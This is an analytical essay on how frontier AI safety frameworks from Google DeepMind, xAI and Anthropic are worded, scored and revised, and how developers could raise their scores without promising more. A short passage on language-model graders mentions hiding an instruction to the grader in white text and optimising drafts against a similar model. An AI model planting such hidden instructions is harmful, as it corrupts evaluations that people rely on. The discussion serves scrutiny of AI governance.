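The puffery cases also point to a weakness in hedging counts, because the statements courts excuse are often confident. The new governance section in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but doesn't say who holds them. Its only hedging term is the "appropriate" in "appropriate oversight". In Frontier Risk's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the governance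 institute GovAI objects that readers can't tell who could block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### Six drafting devices

A drafter can keep a company's options open in several ways. The examples below come from version 3.1, from two versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 2.0, February 2025, and version 3.0, September 2025), and from the framework that xAI issued in August 2025.

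| Device | Example | What the developer can decide later |
|---|---|---|
| Optional verb | xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" | Whether to use them |
| Undefined standard | Google DeepMind, 3.0: it aims to tell governments about an "unmitigated and material risk" | What counts as material |
| Unnamed decider | Google DeepMind, 3.0: "the appropriate governance function" | Who approves a release |
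| Marginal-risk clause | Google DeepMind, 3.0: weak safeguards on other companies' models count in favour of release | How far a competitor's conduct excuses its own |
| Deferred definition | Google DeepMind, 3.1: safeguards "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached" (a dangerous level of capability) | What the safeguards are |
| Free amendment | Google DeepMind, 2.0: "We may change our approach and recommendations over time" | How long the promise lasts |

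The position of a hedge can matter more than its wording. xAI's "may utilize" appears in the part of the framework that explains its scope, so a lawyer could argue that it qualifies every threshold that follows. A program that reads one sentence at a time would count a later "will" as a firm commitment.

Even a well-drafted promise is weaker if the developer can freely amend it. SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change, but it doesn't stop the developer from relaxing a rule it expects to break.

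A company can also divide its promises between documents. Anthropic explains in a footnote to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions, such as SB 53's, in separate compliance frameworks. According to Frontier Risk, OpenAI has also published a separate compliance document, while Google DeepMind seems to have kept everything in one document. Someone who grades only the better-known policy may therefore miss the text that the company wrote with the law in mind.

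### Google DeepMind: versions 2.0 and 3.0

Stelling and colleagues list the changes between these two versions for which Google DeepMind lost marks. The original documents support most of the list, but several changes look different in context.

The best-known change concerns what happens to a safety case after the company releases a model. In version 2.0 it "will be updated" through adversarial testing and new analysis of threats. In version 3.0 safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". A duty became an option, which is exactly the kind of change that a hedging count should catch. These are the counts for the two steps of the misuse process that cover review before release and updates afterwards:

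| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| "will" | 1 | 2 |
| "may" | 1 | 1 |
| Hedging share, counting only "may" | 50% | 33% |
| "appropriate" and "if deemed necessary" | 1 | 3 |
| Hedging share with those phrases included | 67% | 67% |
| "if" | 0 | 2 |

The passage appears to have become firmer when measured with a short word list, but unchanged with a longer one. One reason is that version 2.0 already contained a "may", because updating the safeguards (as opposed to the safety case) was optional. The second reason is that version 3.0 has two new uses of "will". One commits the company to sending material updates for internal review, which is a real but modest duty. The other is in a statement that Google DeepMind "will deem deployment mitigations adequate if" they have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level. This "will" adds very little commitment because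 the company decides what level is acceptable.

The last row shows how simply counting conditions can mislead. The number of "if" clauses rises from zero to two, so a program that treats each one as a conditional commitment would report an improvement. But one of the new clauses lets the company approve its own safeguards, and the other makes a previously unconditional promise optional. A search for "if" would also miss a real condition in Version 2.0, that a full public release takes place "only after" a review.

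The marginal-risk clause is an even clearer example of wording that can mislead the tools, because it has the form of a conditional commitment. Under Google DeepMind's clause, the risk added by releasing a model is "likely low" if other companies' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Suppose a framework has four rules of the form "if a model reaches this level, we will apply these safeguards", and two of them have an observable trigger and action. Condition completeness is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. The developer then adds "If a competitor releases a similar model without these safeguards, we will remove ours." This trigger and action are both observable, so completeness rises to 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, even though a competitor's release can now cancel all four rules. A coder can avoid this by recording whether each condition creates a duty or removes one, and by linking each exemption to the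 rules it affects.

The clause is also less new than the list suggests. Stelling and colleagues report that version 2.0 had no such provision, but that version warned that the company's adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It also allowed lower security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had done no demonstrable harm. Version 3.0 dropped the general warning and made competitors' safeguards a factor in deciding whether Google DeepMind's own are good enough for release. Stelling and colleagues quote version 3.0 as allowing "marginal risk increases relative to competitors to justify deployment decisions", which is a fair summary of the effect but doesn't appear in the document. The new clause is narrower than the old warning, but it seems more likely to affect a decision.

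The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research changed in two ways. The company replaced its 2020–2024 baseline and the example of a doubling with "historical rates", a change that a search for numbers would detect. It also removed the words "can or". Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to that degree, while version 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" in that way. On a literal reading, the threshold has moved from what a model could do to what it has already done. The list from Stelling and colleagues doesn't include this deletion. No simple count would flag it as a loss, and a program with "can" on its list of vague terms would score it as an improvement.

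Version 2.0 set one of its two cyber thresholds at a reduction in attackers' costs of "an order of magnitude or more", compared with using the AI tools of 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm on a severe scale. A search for digits would detect that the year was removed but would miss the removal of the tenfold reduction, which was written in words.

Version 2.0 introduced its three named councils with "such as", so they were examples of "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and the company was free to use others. Both versions use the word "appropriate", so counting it wouldn't reveal the change. A more important loss was the sentence saying that one of the three, the AGI Safety Council, "will periodically review the implementation of the Framework". Version 3.0 is vaguer about who does this review, because it doesn't assign the job to any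 named body, but it is more exact about when, because it includes a yearly assessment of whether the company is following the framework.

Some of the revisions made the promises stronger. Under version 2.0, the company's internal review had to approve a dangerous model only before a full public release, whereas version 3.0 requires approval before any external deployment and, for models that could speed up AI research, before large-scale internal use. Under version 3.0, a model's risk was acceptable "if, for example," it met certain tests. Version 3.1 deleted "for example", which had left room for other grounds. A lawyer trying only to limit the company's legal exposure would probably not have suggested these changes, though new regulation may have required some of them.

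### xAI: a draft and its replacement

xAI (2025) marked its February text as a draft and expected it to apply to "future models not currently in development", so even its firmest sentences didn't cover any model that xAI had or was building. This complicates the comparison with the looser August framework that replaced it.

Within those limits, the softening that Stelling and colleagues found is extensive. The August text uses "may" across three pages where the draft used "would" for commitments. xAI introduces some of these options with the phrase "As necessities dictate". It also dropped its commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. The outside teams that may see its unredacted publications must now be "vetted and qualified", while the draft required only "qualified" teams. The stricter wording mainly gives xAI another reason to refuse access. The changes lowered xAI's marks for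 outside verification, external audit, escalation and information sharing.

A hedging count detects the change from "would" to "may" as long as the researcher has classified "would" as firm. That choice isn't obvious, since "we would notify the police" can be a promise or can describe a plan that nobody has adopted yet.

Counts of numbers and names are less useful here. The August framework includes the limit of 1 in 2 on the MASK honesty benchmark, which AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". In the December framework, xAI (2025) "references standards such as" those of the US standards agency NIST and the international body ISO, and xAI (2026) kept that wording in June. The sentence adds several names to the count, but a company can reference a standard without meeting it.

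### Anthropic: dropping the pause, with reasons

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026 was a larger change, and the company explained it at length. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the two versions. Version 3.0 omits Anthropic's earlier description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. That commitment implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

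Anthropic now lists its own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans include keeping at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop most state hackers is now an industry recommendation, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The recommendations take the form "A frontier developer should make a strong argument that…". Under Zhu's test, such a sentence isn't a commitment, because Anthropic is no longer its subject. A program that selects commitments before measuring hedging would drop the sentence, and the share of hedging in the remaining text might not change.

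The old promise to pause was always weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any competitor was passing, or about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have taken the pause as binding. A tool that analyzed only the main text would therefore overstate how much specificity the new version lost.

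Version 3.0 also reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lagged behind. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The two rules may lead to the same result when competitors' actions are known, but when they are uncertain, the old rule favoured strong safeguards and the new one favours weaker ones. Counting conditions would not detect this reversal, because both versions contain a clause about competitors.

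In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds proved more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't prove that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models arrive before they finish. Second, governments have turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, one company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

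These reasons rest on the claim that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund also cite the policy's supporters, who argue that the burdensome consequences of crossing a threshold gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one.

Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap in addition to its regular risk reports, which will give its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. The roadmap sets public goals for security and other safeguards, which the company calls "not hard commitments". If Anthropic misses a goal, it may be embarrassed, but by its own description it won't have broken a promise.

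Williams and Freund's initial reaction was that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because disclosing high risk in a report would cause less alarm than breaking a promise. They also worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the added transparency. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review of risk reports only in narrow circumstances. It isn't clear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally. If the real problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

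They nevertheless came to see the revision more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. That is a reasonable defence of the company's candour, but the new policy is still less specific than the old one. Outsiders can check whether a risk report appears on time, but it is harder for them to tell in advance what would make Anthropic pause.

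### Which measure catches which change

The table compares the measures on ten changes. The entries for condition extraction show what a careful coder would find by comparing the two versions field by field and also recording exceptions and the strength of the verb. The last column shows what SaferAI's graders or the AI Safety Index's staff and reviewers reported.

| Change | Hedging share | Number count | Named entities | Condition extraction | Human graders |
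|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: safety case "will" become "may be updated" | Flat or wrong direction | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: "2020–2024 rates" become "historical rates" | No | Yes | Yes, as dates | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: "can or has been used" becomes "has been used" | No | No | No | Yes | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind: councils' names removed | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
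| Google DeepMind: marginal-risk clause reaches safeguards | No | No | No | Yes, but a naive count rises | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: sentence on pausing removed | Wrong direction | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1: yearly "updated" becomes "reviewed" | No | No | No | Yes | Not reported |
| xAI: "would" becomes "may" | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards dropped | Partly, through a new "may" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
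| Anthropic: pause commitment dropped | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, in comments |

The sixth row shows a real deletion that lowers the hedging count. Google DeepMind had written only that its response to a dangerous model "may involve" a halt, and deleting that sentence also removed the word "may".

Careful extraction does best on these ten changes, but the comparison favors it. People found the changes by reading, so the sample leaves out any that readers missed. The coder also has to understand exceptions, scope and grammatical subject, which is most of what a human grader does. The simple counts can still help find passages to read, but on these changes they are a poor measure of whether a promise became weaker.

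The scores don't show that Anthropic withdrew its most important promise. Stelling and colleagues discuss the withdrawal, but their score is still for version 2.2. The AI Safety Index raised the company's framework grade despite a reviewer's sharp criticism, and AI Lab Watch had already stopped updating.

### Why the wording doesn't reveal the motive

The sentence "We may update the safety case if necessary" would get the same score whether a lawyer chose the wording to avoid a breach, a scientist chose it because nobody knew yet which test results would call for an update, or an executive chose it because the company had decided to do fewer updates.

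Suppose an outsider considers the three explanations equally likely at first, and thinks they would lead to a "may" 80, 70 and 80 percent of the time. Once a program has found the "may", the probability that the motive was legal caution is:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 35%

Even a perfect detector of vagueness would hardly change the estimate from 33 percent, because all three motives produce vague text so often.

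What a company changed gives a little more evidence of why it made the change. Uncertain science could explain why Google DeepMind gave up a numerical baseline for AI progress. It is a poor explanation for removing the names of committees, or for xAI's switch from saying it would notify the police immediately to saying it may do so. But a company might also make changes like these because its plans changed, without any involvement from lawyers. It might have reorganised its committees, or learned that some cases don't warrant calling the police.

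The timing of a wording change can also help show whether it was made for legal safety. In September 2025 Google DeepMind promised that its framework "will be updated at least once a year". In April 2026 it changed "updated" to "reviewed". SB 53, which had come into force in between, requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to update it as appropriate. The company had been promising more than the law required, and now it promises about the same. A careful lawyer would advise this change, but a sensible engineer might also suggest it, since there is little point in updating a document if the review finds nothing wrong.

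A company's public explanations are the most direct evidence of why it was vague, but they come from the company itself. Anthropic says that in 2023 it intentionally left its higher safety levels largely undefined because it couldn't yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. If so, it deferred the definitions for a scientific reason, although its lawyers may have welcomed the delay too. Readers can test some explanations against what the company does later. If competitors adopted strong safeguards and Anthropic still didn't, its argument about collective action would look much weaker.

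The best evidence of legal caution would be lawyers' comments on an early draft. Attorney-client privilege usually keeps those comments confidential, even when a company ends up in court over a promise in the published document.

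## How a developer could raise its score without promising more

Scorecards and the law pull a developer's drafters in opposite directions. Graders give marks for firm promises, and California can fine a developer for breaking them. The cheapest way to satisfy both is to write text that earns marks but is hard to breach. A drafter could try at least six ways of doing this:

| Route | Scores it would raise | Best defence |
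|---|---|---|
| Swap listed hedging terms for unlisted ones | Hedging share | Someone who reads the sentence |
| Add numbers that bind nothing | Counts of digits and names | Recording what happens when a model reaches the number |
| Set a precise threshold too high | Threshold and condition completeness, SaferAI's marks | Experts who judge the level |
| Copy other developers' best wording | SaferAI's marks | Checks of follow-through |
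| Split commitments between documents | Any tool applied to only one of them | Grading the documents together |
| Write for a language model | Automated grades | Human marks on a sample |

Some of the examples below come from real frameworks. They show what raises a score, and the companies may have had good reasons for their wording.

### New words and idle numbers

A hedging count depends on a list, so a drafter can keep the hedge and change the word. "We may add outside testers" could become "We will have the option of adding outside testers". The developer is exactly as free as before, but the program now finds a firm verb where it used to find a hedging term. In a framework with 40 hedging terms and 60 firm verbs, ten such edits would lower the hedging share from 40% to:

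30 ÷ (30 + 70) = 30%

A human grader would treat the two sentences as equivalent, and a good language model probably would too. The researcher could add "have the option of" to the list, but the drafter could then switch to another phrase.

A developer can just as easily add numbers without promising anything more. "Our staff spent 12,000 hours on testing last year" and "we aim for a residual risk below 1 percent" would both raise a count of digits, and the second looks like a threshold. A coder who extracts thresholds is harder to fool, because the number also needs a unit and a test. But the developer could supply those too and still not say what it will do when a model crosses the threshold, which was the Index reviewers' complaint about xAI's limits.

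### Distant thresholds and borrowed sentences

If a developer raised the threshold in the invented virology rule from 60 percent to 99 percent, both completeness measures would stay the same, and SaferAI's marks probably would too.

A threshold can also take effect too late. Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI credit for its threshold on AI self-improvement, which a model would reach by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". That is unusually exact, but nobody could confirm that a model had crossed the threshold until the acceleration had lasted for months. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, so a model that matched a dangerous competitor might never reach it. Graders could catch such cases by recording how close the developer's best model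 is to each threshold and how much harm a model just below it could do. They would need expertise in biology or hacking, which a text measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

The obvious way for a developer to gain marks from SaferAI is to copy its peers, since adopting their best text on every criterion would earn it 54%. Much of that text makes real promises, which the developer would have to keep or risk a fine. But some passages that scored well commit a company to very little, and another developer could copy the following three without taking on any duties. xAI got 50% for its leaders' commitment to managing risk, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". OpenAI got 50% for defining its protections against misuse, although it called them "potential safeguards" and didn't explicitly commit to them. Google DeepMind got the same mark for measures that its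 protections "may include".

A program that looks for repeated text would find borrowed wording, but it couldn't show whether the borrower had also adopted the practice it describes, as SaferAI hopes companies will.

### The choice of document and the choice of reader

Every tool depends on someone choosing what to grade. Stelling and colleagues left out Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, while the Index's staff used it, so the two scorecards are based on partly different texts. Nothing suggests that Anthropic published a separate document to influence a grade.

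A developer that wanted to raise its score could put its firmest promises in the policy most people read and its exceptions in the compliance document. Graders can guard against this by reading both and scoring the weaker version of any rule that appears in both. This takes more reading and sometimes leads to an argument about which document prevails.

Language-model graders create a different opening, because a developer can run a similar model on its own drafts before publishing one. Suppose a grader gives somewhat different marks to drafts that contain the same commitments, because it consistently prefers certain phrasings, and that these marks have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 points. If the marks follow a bell curve, the best of 20 drafts will on average score about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

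1.87 × 3 ≈ 5.6 points

That is about a third of the 16-point gap between SaferAI's median and its top score, and the developer would have promised nothing new. The developer could also copy the grader's criteria into its headings, or hide an instruction to the grader in white text. A simple program can find hidden text, but headings that match the criteria are legitimate and may help human readers.

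SaferAI publishes suggestions for improvement to help developers fix real gaps, but these also make it even easier to raise a score without promising more. A developer could give the suggestions to a model and ask for the smallest edits that would satisfy them.

### What happened when programs began reading company filings

The best evidence that companies adapt to text measures comes from finance. Loughran and McDonald published their word lists in 2011, and investors built them into programs that read company filings. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examined whether companies then changed how they wrote.

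The researchers first estimated how many of a filing's downloads were by programs, using the internet addresses that downloaded filings in batches. A rise of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads went with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability, which is how easily a program can process the filing. Other downloads had no meaningful link with machine readability, which suggests that the download estimate picks out machine readers.

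The test of wording compared companies' use of Loughran and McDonald's negative words with their use of those in the older Harvard dictionary, which human readers had known about for years. Companies that expected many machine readers began to avoid Loughran and McDonald's words only after 2011, and their use of the Harvard words showed no similar change then. If companies simply had better news to report after 2011, words from both lists should have become rarer.

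According to Quartz's *a 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use*, a later version of the study covered nearly 360,000 annual and quarterly reports from 2003 to 2016. Use of the word "restatement" fell most, followed by "declined", "misstatement", "closure" and "late". Staff at a Canadian insurance company told the editor of a trade magazine that they checked their language with IBM's Watson software. Quartz reports that the most sophisticated companies replace listed words with synonyms that aren't in the dictionary.

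Cao and colleagues found that the same companies also avoided words on the uncertain, weak modal and strong modal lists more than before. If a company cuts "might" and "must" in the same proportion, its hedging terms per hundred words will fall, but its hedging share will stay the same.

The effect extended beyond word lists. In the version published in a finance journal, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) added a second event, the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that takes account of context. They use both events to support their view that machine readers caused the fall in measured negative sentiment. In his summary of *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao reports that the link was stronger among companies with more to gain, such as those needing outside finance, and among those with less risk of being sued.

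That last finding suggests that legal risk discourages this kind of editing. It might also discourage AI developers from deleting hedges to improve their scores, since each deletion would create a promise that California could enforce. It would not discourage them from replacing hedges with synonyms, which adds no new promise.

The study can't show that any investor was misled, because a company can avoid the word "restatement" and still disclose the restated figures. Companies also had an unusually strong motive to avoid such words, since programs were trading on their wording, while nobody is known to trade shares based on the proportion of hedging words in a safety framework.

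### Looking for the same thing among AI developers

There appears to be no direct evidence, and no published study, showing that an AI developer has reworded a framework to raise its score. The method that worked on 360,000 filings wouldn't work on a sample as small as a few dozen versions of a dozen frameworks.

Recent revisions don't look like attempts to raise scores. xAI and Google DeepMind both lost marks from SaferAI after rewriting their frameworks in 2025, and Anthropic has since dropped a promise to pause that bears on one of SaferAI's more heavily weighted criteria. But Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They expect this pressure to produce improvements, but it could equally produce cosmetic changes.

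Two facts in SaferAI's own data invite suspicion. The first is that G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Most of its advantage came from one dimension:

| Dimension | G42 | Median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 17% | 16% | 1 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 18% | 17% | 1 |
| Risk treatment | 24% | 21% | 3 |
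| Risk governance | 38% | 20% | 18 |

Governance therefore accounts for 18 of the 23 points. G42 got 90% each for promising annual external audits, for its channels for reporting concerns, and for sharing information with peers and government. A company can write such promises without solving any scientific problem, so advice from someone who knows the criteria would help most with these.

The innocent explanation is that SaferAI advised G42 to do what SaferAI thinks good risk management requires, then gave it credit for doing so. This seems the more likely explanation, because SaferAI disclosed its role and a framework written purely to please its graders could have scored far more than 24%. But the graders still had a stake in the result. Someone outside SaferAI could settle the matter with fairly little effort by marking G42's framework without seeing the existing scores.

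On 16 of the 65 criteria, a developer outside the leading five has the top mark. Such companies may find ambitious text easy to write, but Stelling and colleagues also offer the innocent explanation that they have good practices the leaders could learn from. Amazon, for example, has nearly three pages on security, as one would expect from a company that runs data centres for other businesses.

Sixteen is also fewer than it sounds. Seven of the twelve developers are outside the leading five, so if top marks fell at random, those seven would have about:

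65 × 7 ÷ 12 ≈ 38

The theory that companies score well by making promises they don't expect to have to keep fits even less well for promises to stop development at a dangerous level. Companies far from the frontier should find this promise the easiest to make, because they don't expect to reach that level. Yet the four highest marks for it, all 50%, went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which are all in the leading five. The theory may explain a few of the sixteen marks, but not the general pattern.

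### When caution looks like failure

Scoring text can also err in the opposite direction, by marking down a developer that does more than it promises. Suppose a rubric covers ten good practices, and two invented companies approach it differently:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Practices it actually follows | 9 | 4 |
| Practices it promises | 3 | 10 |
| Promises it keeps | 3 | 4 |
| Score for its text | 30% | 100% |
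| Share of promises kept | 100% | 40% |

By this measure A is the safer company, but a scorecard based on text puts B far ahead. The quickest way for A to get a better grade is to promise more, whether or not it changes what it does. Stelling and colleagues accept that their own marks can be too high or too low.

Ranking companies by the share of promises they keep would fix B's score, but a company that made one easy promise and kept it would get 100%. Scoring every company against the same list of promises solves this, because no company can then raise its score by leaving out the difficult ones.

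A developer can also lose marks by being open about a limit. Anthropic got 75% for external audit after promising third-party reviews about once a year and saying that they would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42 got 90% for annual audits to verify compliance with its framework. As described, those audits would not test substantive outcomes either. G42 also promised to seek outside expert advice, which may explain the difference. Even so, a drafter comparing the two marks might conclude that it is better not to mention the limit.

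### Publishing a record of changes

A change log lists what a developer changed in its framework and why. Stelling and colleagues recommend one because outsiders can't otherwise tell changes that reflect lessons learned from changes that weaken a promise. They cite Anthropic's long explanation of version 3 to show that keeping one is feasible.

A log would show a raised threshold or a commitment that had moved to another document. It wouldn't help with a framework's first version, and a developer that writes its own log can leave things out. Zhu found that developers hadn't mentioned 30 percent of their changes at all. A complete comparison of the old and new text, published beside the reasons, would show the omitted changes. A program could produce one in seconds, and outsiders can already make one if they have saved the old version.

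The greater harm may be to the framework itself. Nils Paellmann, who used to work in investor relations at T-Mobile, told Quartz that his team altered as few words as possible from one quarter to the next because they knew programs checked for changes. A developer that has to defend every edit in public might likewise leave a bad threshold unchanged.

### Checking what companies did

Checking whether developers keep their promises targets overpromising directly. xAI's failure to publish a model card for Grok 4 was easy to spot because anyone could look for the document. Most promises are harder to check, as the largest study of this kind shows.

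In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

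All sixteen companies were scored on the same 30 indicators, so none could gain by having promised less. But a company could keep some promises, and score points for them, without changing much. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and tracing the origin of content, largely because half of them made no audio or image models and so met the requirements automatically. The International AI Safety Report (2025) also names this as the area where companies showed the highest commitment. Every company got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a US government consortium.

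Protecting model weights (the files that would let a thief run the model) scored lowest, and eleven companies got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits their other results. Three companies met two of the three indicators and two others must have met one, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48. Some of the companies with zero may protect their weights well without saying so, since the commitments mostly didn't require them to publish evidence and security details can help attackers. A check that relies on public documents again gives such companies a low score.

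Vague promises also make the checks unreliable. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 75.6 percent of the time. Chance alone would have made them disagree about half the time, so Krippendorff's alpha is roughly:

1 − (0.244 ÷ 0.498) ≈ 0.51

This is well below Krippendorff's minimum, although the whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on final marks. Wang and colleagues say ambiguous wording was a main source of the disagreement. For example, one commitment asked companies to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to decide what would count. So when a developer keeps its promises vague, it is harder to show that it broke them.

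Scoring also takes a lot of work. The two scorers made 960 initial judgements between them, each with a source and a quotation, and the team reviewed hundreds of documents. Wang and colleagues would shift some of this work to the companies, for instance by having them report, six months after making a promise, what they had done. They particularly want companies to say whether they did anything they wouldn't have done without the promise.

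Some checks require evidence beyond a company's own account. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but judged that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute also concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

### Sending in an auditor

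An outside auditor can see records that the public doesn't, and could therefore credit Company A for the six practices it follows but has not promised to follow. An auditor could also find out whether a developer had tested a model half-heartedly to keep it below a threshold.

An auditor who checks only compliance will pass a developer whose framework requires almost nothing, and the developer can then advertise the result. To catch a threshold set too high, the auditor must also judge the framework itself. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor also has some influence over how strict the audit is.

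Audits cost more and take more staff time than any scorecard, and the developer has to trust outsiders with secrets. The public also has to trust the auditor's account of confidential evidence, whereas readers can check SaferAI's marks against the quotations printed beside them. Publishing the audit's scope, methods and any failures would reduce this problem without revealing security details.

### Keeping the criteria secret

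Developers can't tailor their documents to criteria they haven't seen. Part of the Index's scoring is already hidden from them, because its reviewers choose their own weights and keep their grades confidential.

Keeping the questions secret would make most of the six routes harder to use, but it would also remove the main strength of SaferAI's method, that anyone can dispute a mark. Developers would no longer know what to improve. A grader that also advised companies, as SaferAI advised G42, would face much more suspicion if no one else knew the questions.

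As a compromise, graders could publish most of the criteria and hold back a few on the same subjects until the grades came out. This would copy the comparison between the two dictionaries. A developer whose marks rose only on the published criteria had probably written for the test, while one whose marks rose on both sets had probably improved its framework. Graders would need new hidden criteria for every round, which would make scores harder to compare over time. And with only a few hidden criteria for each developer, a small difference between the two sets could easily be due to chance.
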